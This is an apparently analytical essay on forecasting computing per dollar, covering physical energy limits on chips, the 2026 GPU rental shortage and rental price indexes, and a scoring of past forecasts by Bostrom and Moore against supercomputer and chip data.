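| 50% | 40% | 49% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

Rivalry can have the opposite effect. If exactly one of four methods will win, each might have a 25 percent chance, but the chance that one succeeds is 100 percent. If the four methods were independent, it would be 68 percent. The contest between EUV and its rivals was partly like this, since the industry wanted a successor to deep ultraviolet light and ASML dropped electron beams to concentrate on EUV. So the argument that one of many candidates would succeed was eventually right about lithography, but it gave no reason to expect a winner by 2005, or even by 2012.

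A larger problem is that one success may add too little. Doubling every two years for fifteen years requires 7.5 doublings, or a 181-fold gain. Even if we generously assume that each of the eight candidates would double computing per dollar if it succeeded, the expected total is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 doublings in fifteen years, a doubling time of more than nine years. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of four or more successes is only about 6 percent. Progress could therefore slow severely despite an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

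Assuming the same 20 percent for every candidate is also unrealistic. Gate-all-around transistors have already succeeded, but their gain is modest. Reversible logic might save far more energy, but it may never work outside the laboratory. Forecasters will be too optimistic if they add up the large gains promised by distant technologies while assuming the high success rate of near-term ones.

New technologies also have to beat conventional chips, which keep improving. Markov noted in 2014 that conventional chips, even after slowing down, were still improving faster than the most viable alternatives. Suppose a new device is ten times better than today's chips but needs ten years of development. If conventional chips double every two years, they will be 32 times better by then, and the device will arrive too late. If they double every five years, they will be only four times better, and the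 device will be 2.5 times better than they are. A slowdown therefore helps replacements, as it helped specialised chips, and this gives the inductive argument some support, although a replacement may still need many years to reach volume production.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physical limits show how far growth could go if engineers succeeded at everything else. The best known for computing is Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit forces a memory cell that could be in either of two states into one of them. This halves the number of possible states and reduces the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The entropy has to go somewhere, so the cell releases heat of at least

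E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov.

Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to switch one logic gate in a modern chip at 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, which is at least 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. Chips can't necessarily become 35,000 times more efficient, because one arithmetic operation switches many transistors, each transistor needs extra energy to keep random heat from flipping it, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them.

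One way to reduce the minimum energy in the formula is to lower the temperature. Superconducting circuits already run at about 4 K, where the bound is 75 times lower than at 300 K. But even a perfect refrigerator in a 300 K room needs 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 K. Adding the original joule brings the total to 75, which exactly cancels the advantage. Superconducting logic could still use less energy than today's chips, because today's chips use far more than the minimum, but cooling alone can't bring total energy use below the room-temperature minimum.

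Chips could also avoid Landauer's bound on erasure by using reversible logic, which erases nothing because it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Markov describes experimental superconducting circuits that used less energy than the bound but did not seem to scale to large sizes. He also notes that wires and the circuits that boost their signals use 30 to 60 percent of the energy in conventional chips. If reversible gates used no energy but everything else stayed the same, a chip would become only 1.7 to 3.3 times as efficient. To improve on that, designers would need to recover the energy in the wires too.

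### How much room conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit, for chips that use ordinary CMOS circuits and lose the energy of every switch as heat. They chose 4-bit arithmetic because it needs the least energy. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

The first term is for the transistors. Q is the energy to switch one, and N is the number that switch during an operation. The second term is for the wires, assuming that each transistor that switches charges one wire of length L and capacitance c per metre to a voltage V.

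| Quantity | Range in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure for N, 30, comes from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically, about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at once. The upper figure allows for the control circuits around the multiplier. The theoretical minimum voltage is 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues considered anything below 0.1 volts unrealistic in a practical chip.

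They drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the limit each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, they assumed that the minimum energy rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule.

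The standard deviation was 0.7 powers of ten, a factor of about five in either direction. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency, which can be used to estimate how many years the remaining improvement would take.

| Estimate of the limit | Room above the H100 | Doublings | Years at 2.7 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 41 times | 5.4 | 14 |
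| Central | 207 times | 7.7 | 21 |
| One standard deviation higher | 1,040 times | 10.0 | 27 |

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, the central estimate is about 2043. Nvidia has already achieved some of the possible improvement. The B300's rated power and peak speed imply about 2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 140 times. At 4 bits, the remaining factor is larger, about 370, because real chips have gained less from shorter numbers than the square rule assumes.

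These figures cover only energy, but a buyer pays for both chips and electricity. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the hardware were free, the total would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, a factor of 11. Multiplying this by the 207-fold gain in efficiency gives a maximum of about 2,300 times as much computing per dollar, or 11 doublings. With the lower estimate in the table, the maximum is about 450 times.

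Both figures exceed the 181-fold gain from fifteen years of doubling every two years. So the energy limit doesn't rule out a fifteen-year forecast at that rate starting from the H100, but forecasts for thirty years or more exceed it unless electricity becomes cheaper or engineers abandon ordinary CMOS. The true maximum is lower than 2,300 because chips also cost money.

Curve fitting can produce much higher limits. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to Koh and Magee's data on computing per dollar, and the median curve allowed a further gain of 20 powers of ten. The analysis gave a 95 percent chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain. His measure covers speed per dollar and leaves out the cost of running the machine, so his results don't strictly contradict the energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimate. But a buyer who paid for electricity could not get 100,000 times as much computing per dollar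 within that limit.

### Limits that engineers got around

Markov warns that many published limits are either too loose to matter or easy to get around. One estimate based on fundamental physics has Moore's law lasting another 150 years, and a second has it lasting 600. The industry consensus when he was writing was 10 to 20 years, because it included manufacturing and financial constraints. Sandberg repeats the calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its matter would then be in a state like a black hole or a piece of the Big Bang, so the figure doesn't help with a forecast for 2040.

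Tighter limits depend on engineering assumptions, which engineers can change. Optics textbooks give the smallest spot size as the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture (NA), or 69 nanometres for 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.4. Chip makers went below that by distorting their masks to cancel the blur. The limit still held for a single simple image, but it didn't apply to the manufacturers' new method.

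Leakage is another example. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked about 10 billionths of an ampere, as older transistors did, the chip would lose 520 watts while idle. Ho and colleagues calculate that with the leakage of some modern FinFETs, it would lose about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage, which helped to end Dennard scaling, is therefore no longer the main obstacle to efficient chips, although supply voltages have hardly fallen.

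The estimate by Ho and colleagues belongs among these tighter limits. It does not apply to fully reversible circuits, or to some devices that reduce energy loss by other physical effects, which they deliberately excluded. It also depends heavily on the assumed voltage, because lowering that from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy for charging wires by a factor of 36. The figure of 207 is a reasonable central estimate for the present kind of chip, but there is more uncertainty than the table shows about whether chips will stay that kind.

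### Why a limit gives no date

A limit rules out forecasts that go beyond it, but even if the limit is known exactly, the time needed to reach it depends on the rate of progress. A 207-fold gain takes 15 years if efficiency doubles every two years and 46 years if it doubles every six.

Progress can stop long before it reaches a physical limit, as it did with the speed of airliners. Chips could stop getting cheaper if a new factory cost more than its improvements could earn back.

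The energy limit sets a latest possible date for the end of growth at a given rate. At a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, which doubles computing per dollar every 2.3 years, it would grow 2,300-fold in about 26 years. Anyone who expects that rate to last longer needs to explain which assumption behind the limit will fail. The limit provides no evidence that growth will end sooner, so that forecast needs evidence about costs, demand or the supply of workable ideas.

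## Allowing for shortages, rental prices and budgets

Computing can become more expensive while chips get better. In October 2025, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By March 2026 it cost $2.35, although the H100 was more than three years old and Nvidia was selling chips that were more than twice as fast. A forecast based only on the speeds and prices of new chips would have missed this increase.

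For someone who rents, the price to watch is that of a petaFLOP-hour, which is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second for one hour:

cost per petaFLOP-hour = rent per GPU-hour / peak speed in petaFLOP/s.

If a new chip is 2.3 times as fast as the old one but rents for three times as much, computing has become 30 percent more expensive. In Epoch AI's purchase-price series, computing per dollar increased steeply during 2025, just before rental prices started to rise.

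### What a renter pays for

Rents in 2026 were well above what the chips cost their owners. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's cost of owning a GB300 in July 2026 at $2.31 an hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median advertised rent of a B300, a version of the same chip, at $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 with a longer commitment. Even the lower rent is more than twice the large company's cost, but smaller cloud companies probably pay more for chips and loans, so not all of the difference is profit.

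Nvidia's margin is part of that cost. Nvidia kept 74.8 percent of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so about a quarter of what its customers paid went toward making the products.

Memory is now the largest part of the manufacturing cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If Nvidia's chips are typical, memory accounts for at most 16 percent of their selling price (0.25 × 0.63). If a shortage doubled the price of memory, the price of a chip would then rise by up to 16 percent if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, or by up to 63 percent if it kept its margin at the same percentage.

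Chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. IREN, which builds data centres and rents out Nvidia chips, reported much more revenue than it would need to cover those costs. Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* describes a five-year contract worth $22 million a year per megawatt and a shorter one worth over $40 million. At Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt, the first contract would repay the cost of the building and chips in about two years and the second in about one. These payback times are rough because newer chips cost more than those in Epoch AI's May estimate.

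Such returns should attract competitors who would bring rents down, but new capacity takes a long time to build. IREN quotes an estimate from the property company JLL that construction of a 50-megawatt data centre takes 18 months on average, before the chips are installed. Some owners also have chips they can't run. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok* reports that Amazon bought about €4.3 billion worth of GB300 racks in October 2026 that are standing idle because it lacks the equipment to power them. Until more capacity comes online, renters compete for what exists, and the rent depends more on what the work is worth to them than on what the computing costs to supply.

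### How rents rose in 2026

Until late 2025, rents fell, as a forecaster would expect. In the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025. Most observers expected rents to fall further as Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. By November 2025, so many of these chips were on the market that a B200 rented for only $0.28 an hour more than an H200, according to Tunguz (2026), a technology investor using data from the price tracker Ornn.

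Demand then grew faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the spread of freely available AI models, to image and video generation, and above all to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot. In January 2026 a memory shortage made things worse. Contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in new servers, were heading for about five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled orders because the servers no longer looked profitable, which kept some new capacity off the market.

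By February, SemiAnalysis listed H100s as sold out for on-demand rental, which requires no long commitment. In June the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, said its suppliers would charge about 94 percent more for B200s when its contracts came up for renewal in October. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) also reports that a buyer of 1,000 new GPUs faced a wait of 12 to 15 months.

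Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced its second price rise in three months on 17 September, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash of Reuters. From 1 October, its on-demand hourly rate went from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200 and from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Nvidia told investors in November that some customers were renewing multi-year contracts for H100s and similar chips at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60 percent since the chip's launch. "Up to twice" describes the most expensive renewals, not the average, and Nvidia benefits when customers believe that old chips keep their value.

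The first sign of a reversal came on 4 December, when SemiAnalysis posted that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10 percent in November. Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* reports that this was the first monthly fall ever for many contracts, and that SemiAnalysis did not blame weak demand. At about the same time, SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres, cut its rates for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

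### Why the indexes disagree

Sources report different rental prices for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two of them for the same week in October. The next table adds Sarı's medians and Nebius's rate.

| H100 rent in autumn 2026 | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Completed rentals, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 2.74 |
| Median advertised on-demand rate, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 3.53 |
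| Median advertised on-demand rate, November (Sarı) | 3.92 |
| Median advertised rate with a commitment, November (Sarı) | 3.26 |
| Nebius, on demand, from October (Asianet Newsable) | 4.50 |

Part of the spread comes from the difference between asking prices and the prices people pay. According to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*, buyers in private deals in April 2026 paid an average of $3.82 for a B200, 27 percent below the listed rate of $5.24. For a B300 the discount was 22 percent.

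Advertised rates also lag behind demand. A company that rents out GPUs on demand usually keeps its price fixed and lets the number of customers vary, raising the price only when it is confident its machines will stay rented. By February 2026 on-demand H100s were sold out, so their quoted prices were of little use to a new customer.

An index that combines several kinds of rental can also hide a change in one of them. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, although prices for one-year contracts rose by almost 40 percent between October and March. SemiAnalysis chooses providers whose prices move with the market, but it combines their rates with data from its contract surveys and gives the largest cloud companies more weight than smaller ones.

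In a severe shortage, buyers can pay more than the typical advertised rate. Sarı's November median for an H200 is $4.61 an hour, but Sen cites an Ornn transaction price of $6.53. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100; the main difference is that it has more and faster memory. Yet between January and October 2026, rents rose 160 percent for the H200 and only 35 percent for the H100, according to Ornn data that Asianet Newsable took from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Customers were paying for memory, which a price per FLOP does not measure.

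Some price indexes move because the products in them change. Sarı's median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group includes the B200 and B300, which few if any companies were renting out in 2024, so much of the increase may come from better chips entering the sample.

The size of the order matters too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied to SemiAnalysis that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rising sharply for large, well-connected clusters. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX sells such capacity, although he was also publicly looking for GB300s to rent. The distinction is sensible, because a cluster with a lower hourly price can cost more overall if it takes longer to finish the job. In a made-up example from Trading Center, an Italian financial site,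 a customer gets a 10 percent discount per GPU-hour on a cluster that takes 20 percent longer, and ends up paying 8 percent more.

S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for oil and gas, responded to this confusion by launching 16 daily price assessments for rented GPUs. They cover four chips, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible service, each quoted per GPU-hour and per million tokens (pieces of words) that an AI model produces.

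### Whether rented computing became cheaper

To test whether better chips made up for higher rents, a forecaster can compare an H100 in late 2025 with a B200 in late 2026 at the same precision. For 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak speed is 0.989 petaFLOP/s and the B200's is 2.25. The H100 contract of October 2025 therefore cost

$1.70 / 0.989 = $1.72 per petaFLOP-hour.

A B200 matches that price if it rents for 1.72 × 2.25 = $3.87 an hour. If computing per dollar had kept doubling every two years, the rent a year later would have been $2.74.

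In April 2026 the B200 was almost exactly at the break-even point. Compute Desk's average of $3.82 in private trades comes to $1.70 per petaFLOP-hour. So half a year into the shortage, a renter who moved from an old H100 contract to a new B200 one paid about the same for a calculation. (Compute Desk's trades may not all have been for one year.)

Rents then rose further. Baseten's suppliers asked for 94 percent more from October. The new rent would be below $3.87 only if the old one was below $2.00. That is unlikely for a chip more than twice as fast as an H100, since SemiAnalysis estimates that a similar chip, the GB200, already costs a large owner $1.86.

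For late 2026, the closest public figure to the price of a one-year B200 contract is Sarı's median price for a B300 rented with a commitment, which mixes contracts of different lengths. The B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the B200 but usually rents for more, so using its price makes Blackwell look slightly more expensive than it is. The table also applies the discount that Compute Desk found in April, in case buyers were still getting it.

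| Comparison at 16 bits | H100, October 2025 | Blackwell, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $2.60 an hour, or $2.63 per petaFLOP-hour | B200 at $7.99, or $3.55 | +35% |
| With a commitment, advertised rate | $1.70 an hour, or $1.72 per petaFLOP-hour | B300 at $5.02, or $2.23 | +30% |
| With a commitment, after a 22% discount | $1.70 an hour, or $1.72 per petaFLOP-hour | B300 at $3.92, or $1.74 | +1% |

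The on-demand row compares the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range with Sarı's median, so part of its 35 percent may come from differences between the two indexes. Even the most favourable row shows no improvement, so rented 16-bit computing did not become cheaper that year and probably became more expensive, whereas the long-run trend implied a 29 percent fall.

The answer changes for a program that can use 4-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it runs such a program at its 8-bit speed of about 2 petaFLOP/s, while the B300 reaches 14. At the advertised rates with a commitment, the cost per petaFLOP-hour falls from $0.86 on the H100 to $0.36 on the B300. Like other gains from shorter numbers, this one can't be repeated many times.

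Software and memory can also lower the cost of useful work. SemiAnalysis claims that Blackwell chips running the most advanced models now produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year earlier, a much larger gain than peak speed alone could give. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. According to ITHome, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. AI was therefore getting cheaper for people who bought tokens, even though computing power was not getting cheaper to rent.

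### Growth that comes from spending

Total computing power kept growing through the shortage because buyers spent more. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months, or 1.32 times a year. If price-performance contributed its usual half a doubling a year, the other 0.82 came from spending, which must have risen by about 77 percent a year. If chips stopped getting cheaper and spending kept growing at that rate, total computing power would still double every 15 months.

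The largest AI companies' budgets are growing fast enough to outweigh almost any rise in rental prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If rental prices rise 30 percent, a company that quadruples its budget gets about three times as much computing, while a university department with a fixed budget gets 23 percent less.

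AI researchers were once in a worse position than that department. Moravec recalled that their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, by a factor of about a thousand between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s. Someone in 1965 who correctly forecast this fall in cost, and concluded that AI programs would soon have a thousand times as much computing, would have been wrong for over twenty years. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI laboratories to get the best hardware, but expected a shorter wait if funders came to appreciate what AI could do. Funders have since done so on a scale his paper doesn't suggest.

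Spending on AI chips can't keep growing this fast for long. Buyers spent about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At 77 percent growth a year, that would reach about $1 trillion a quarter by the end of 2030. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing their investment. In a case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. When budgets level off, total computing power will grow only as fast as price-performance. Slower growth in demand should also lower rents, so computing may get cheaper for renters just as growth in total supply slows.

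### A passing shortage or a lasting one

The current shortage may be temporary. GPUs were also scarce in 2023 and 2024, and the price of one-year H100 contracts then fell by more than 40 percent by October 2025. High rents are again giving suppliers a strong reason to expand. Some of the demand may also be precautionary. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, and customers refusing to give up capacity they have already secured. Both habits raise rents during a shortage, and rents could fall quickly once people stop expecting one.

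CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that new US export restrictions have left spare capacity in parts of Asia. It also reports that SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s to new customers because Anthropic might not renew its contract for them, though neither company had confirmed this. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX's lower rates were bringing the price for small customers closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and don't regard them as a collapse in prices.

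Those who expect a lasting shortage point to memory and power. Akash Network (2026), a company that rents out computing power, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that server memory will keep getting more expensive through the second half of 2027. It also cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, costs $7.8 million, compared with $3.99 million for a GB300 rack, partly because its memory costs about 435 percent more. At those prices, the new rack has to be almost twice as fast just to match the GB300's computing per dollar. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly through multi-year memory deals. These deals suggest that Nvidia doesn't expect memory to become plentiful soon, though they also give memory makers a reason to build factories.

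S&P Global Energy's researchers estimate that the GPU servers expected by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $2.3 trillion to build and equip. Nebius expects to sell all its 2027 capacity and thinks 2028 may be similar, according to Ko's *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Nebius was defending its business to worried investors, so its forecast deserves less weight than the memory prices.

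Even a permanent shortage would not necessarily stop computing from getting cheaper. If suppliers' margins rise and stay high, rents jump once and then fall as fast as costs do. The trend slows permanently only if the cost of supplying a calculation falls more slowly, for example because memory stays expensive or because power costs more for each new data centre. The following table shows three cases, all starting from the advertised price of $2.23 per petaFLOP-hour in late 2026. The rates of decline are assumptions, not estimates. In the first case, rents return by late 2028 to the trend that started at $1.72 in 2025 and halves every two years. In the second, margins stay high but costs halve every two years. In the third, costs take six years to halve.

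| October | Shortage ends by 2028 | Margins stay high | Costs fall slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.17 | $1.58 | $1.99 |
| 2028 | $0.61 | $1.12 | $1.77 |
| 2030 | $0.30 | $0.56 | $1.41 |

Permanently higher margins would put renters less than two years behind the old trend. That delay matters a good deal to someone buying computing in 2028 but very little in a fifteen-year forecast. A slower decline in costs would matter much more over fifteen years, because computing per dollar would grow less than sixfold instead of 181-fold.

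Rental prices for old chips should help show which of these cases is occurring. An H100 would have to rent for about $0.60 an hour in October 2028 to match the first column and about $1.75 to match the third. The 10 percent fall in November 2026 fits any of them, since one month of data isn't enough to tell whether a shortage has ended or only paused. Memory contracts are a better early guide for telling the second column from the third, because rents can fall for a while as margins shrink, even if expensive memory keeps the cost of supplying a calculation high.

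## Scoring earlier forecasts

People have published dated forecasts of computing power since the 1960s. Most of those dates have passed, so the forecasts for those years can be checked now, unlike a forecast for 2040.

### Rules for scoring

Before scoring a forecast, a scorer should establish which quantity it predicted, for what date, and how much uncertainty the forecaster stated. She also needs a simple method for the forecast to beat, usually the naive trend, which extends the recent growth rate.

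The hardest part of scoring these forecasts is defining the quantity they predict. Bostrom gave dates for hardware as powerful as a human brain, but nobody knows how much computing a brain does. His 2005 postscript describes a planned brain simulation so detailed that it would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his own upper estimate. The scores below therefore cover only whether computers reached the stated number of operations per second.

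Errors are easiest to compare in doublings:

error = log₂(actual / forecast).

If a forecaster expected a 32-fold gain and the actual gain was 16-fold, the error is minus one doubling. Multiplying the error by the doubling time converts it into years. An error of one doubling after ten years is ordinary, since the 95 percent interval in the earlier random-walk example with independent shocks extended 1.9 doublings to each side of the forecast.

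Few of these forecasters gave probabilities, so no one can check whether their 90 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. A wide range that contains the outcome also deserves less credit than a narrow one that does.

### Bostrom's dates for supercomputers

Bostrom started from a machine that performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second in December 1997. The fastest computer then was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. TOP500 ranks the fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves large systems of equations. Its *ASCI Red* lists the machine's speed as 1.34 × 10¹² operations per second in November 1997, with a theoretical peak of 1.83 × 10¹².

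| Target, operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's range | First machine above it on Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | Start of 2014 | Start of 2022 | 2015–2024 | Summit, June 2018 |

Both outcomes fall within Bostrom's ranges. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists Blue Gene/L at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and its *June 2018* (2018) lists Summit at 1.22 × 10¹⁷. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10¹⁷ when it came online in June 2016. That date is also within his range, and it may be the fairer one to use because his starting figure is close to the peak of 1.45 × 10¹² that TOP500 lists for ASCI Red in June 1997.

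The ranges were wide, though. Any steady doubling time between 13 and 20 months would have put the 10¹⁷ machine between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom's two doubling times, 12 and 18 months, would have led to speeds in June 2018 that differed by a factor of about 110. The actual speed was 2.6 doublings above the slower forecast and 4.2 doublings below the faster one.

Still, he did better than he would have by simply extending the earlier trend. He wrote that the doubling time had been two years until about fifteen years earlier. Extending that rate would have put the two machines in 2010 and 2030. The speed of the fastest machine actually doubled about every 15 months from ASCI Red to Summit.

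Bostrom's forecast of 2000 looks even better, but only because two errors cancelled. He expected 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2019, and Summit passed that level six months before the deadline. But he had started from IBM's plan for a Blue Gene machine with 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), the machine IBM delivered reached only 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in November 2005, 1.8 doublings short. From that speed, his two-year doubling time would have given late 2022, but growth was faster than he assumed.

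### The same test at a fixed budget

A government can buy a faster machine by spending more, so directly testing Bostrom's price version of Moore's law requires the machines' prices, not just these dates.

ASCI Red cost $55 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. Blue Gene/L was one of two supercomputers covered by a $290 million contract, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002). Tech Monitor puts Blue Gene/L's share at about $100 million. WikiChip estimates that Summit cost about $200 million. The table converts these prices to 2018 dollars using US consumer prices.

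| Machine | Linpack speed, trillion operations per second | Price, million 2018 dollars | Operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, November 1997 | 1.34 | 86 | 16,000 |
| Blue Gene/L, November 2005 | 281 | 129 | 2.2 million |
| Summit, June 2018 | 122,300 | 200 | 610 million |

Speed per dollar doubled about every 16 months over the whole period and about every 19 months between Blue Gene/L and Summit. Of the 16.5 doublings in speed, 15.3 came from cheaper computing and 1.2 from larger budgets. By contrast, larger budgets account for most of the recent growth in AI computing power.

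A buyer with ASCI Red's budget of $86 million could therefore have bought about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and 5 × 10¹⁶ in 2018. At the rate of improvement between Blue Gene/L and Summit, the same budget would have bought 10¹⁷ operations per second around the end of 2019. Both of Bostrom's ranges are still correct under the stricter test.

The prices are rough, but most of the uncertainty is small compared with fifteen doublings. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) gives $46 million for ASCI Red, which would change its speed per dollar by a quarter of a doubling. For Summit, PBS (2014) reports a $325 million deal that also covered a sister machine, Sierra. Together they reached 194,000 trillion operations per second, or about 600 million per dollar, which is close to the table's figure. Internet News' *IBM's Blue Gene Supercomputer is For Sale*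 gives a starting price of $1.5 million. If that was the price of one rack, the largest version, with 64 racks, would have cost $96 million.

Blue Gene/L is the most doubtful entry, because it was unusually good value. The US government's price also may not have covered all of the more than $100 million that IBM had spent on research for it, while Rupp's figure of $270 million for TaihuLight includes research, software and the building. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm to be assembled in New Mexico* describes a machine from about the same time as Blue Gene/L that cost $90 million and ran at 41.5 trillion operations per second. Its peak speed per dollar was about an eighth of Blue Gene/L's. A laboratory that needed a machine like Red Storm would have reached 10¹⁴ on ASCI Red's budget two or three years later, still before the end of 2008.

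A doubling every 19 months is also faster than the doubling every two years or more that GPU buyers saw over roughly the same period. Part of the explanation is that supercomputer builders added GPUs, a change they can make only once. Blue Gene/L used only general-purpose processors, while each of Summit's 4,356 nodes had six Nvidia GPUs. Growth was already slowing when Summit appeared. The combined speed of all 500 listed machines rose 63 percent in the year to June 2018, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) calls well below the trend up to 2013.

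### Moore's forecasts

Moore forecast in 1965 that a chip would have about 65,000 components in 1975. This was one doubling too high, since the chip he plotted for 1975 had about 32,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* likewise counts nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten. Moore made his forecast by extending the existing trend, so naive extrapolation did well in this case.

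Moore also scored his own forecast, using a charge-coupled memory chip with 16,384 bits. He counted two components per bit, which left the chip one doubling short of the forecast. Counting one per bit would have left it two doublings short.

Moore predicted in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that. Extended to 1995, his forecast gives about 190 million components. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) expected the 64-megabit memory chip to go on sale in 1995 or 1996. Such a chip has at least 67 million transistors, so the forecast was up to 1.5 doublings too high after twenty years.

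Moore could have made a better forecast by trusting his own analysis. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced a 640-fold gain in sixteen years, and extending only that trend gives about 105 million components on a chip in 1995. But he delayed the predicted slowdown by five years because he knew Intel was about to announce larger charge-coupled memories, which it never sold. He later blamed "too much information".

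The same speech lets us check his 1965 forecast that the cost per component would halve every eighteen months. By his account, a transistor in 1995 cost about a ten-millionth as much as the first planar transistor did in 1960. That is 23 halvings in 35 years, or one every eighteen months. The rate he proposed for five years was therefore about right for 35, though the match is partly luck because he compares a transistor sold alone with one of four million on a memory chip.

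### Moravec's thousand-dollar machine

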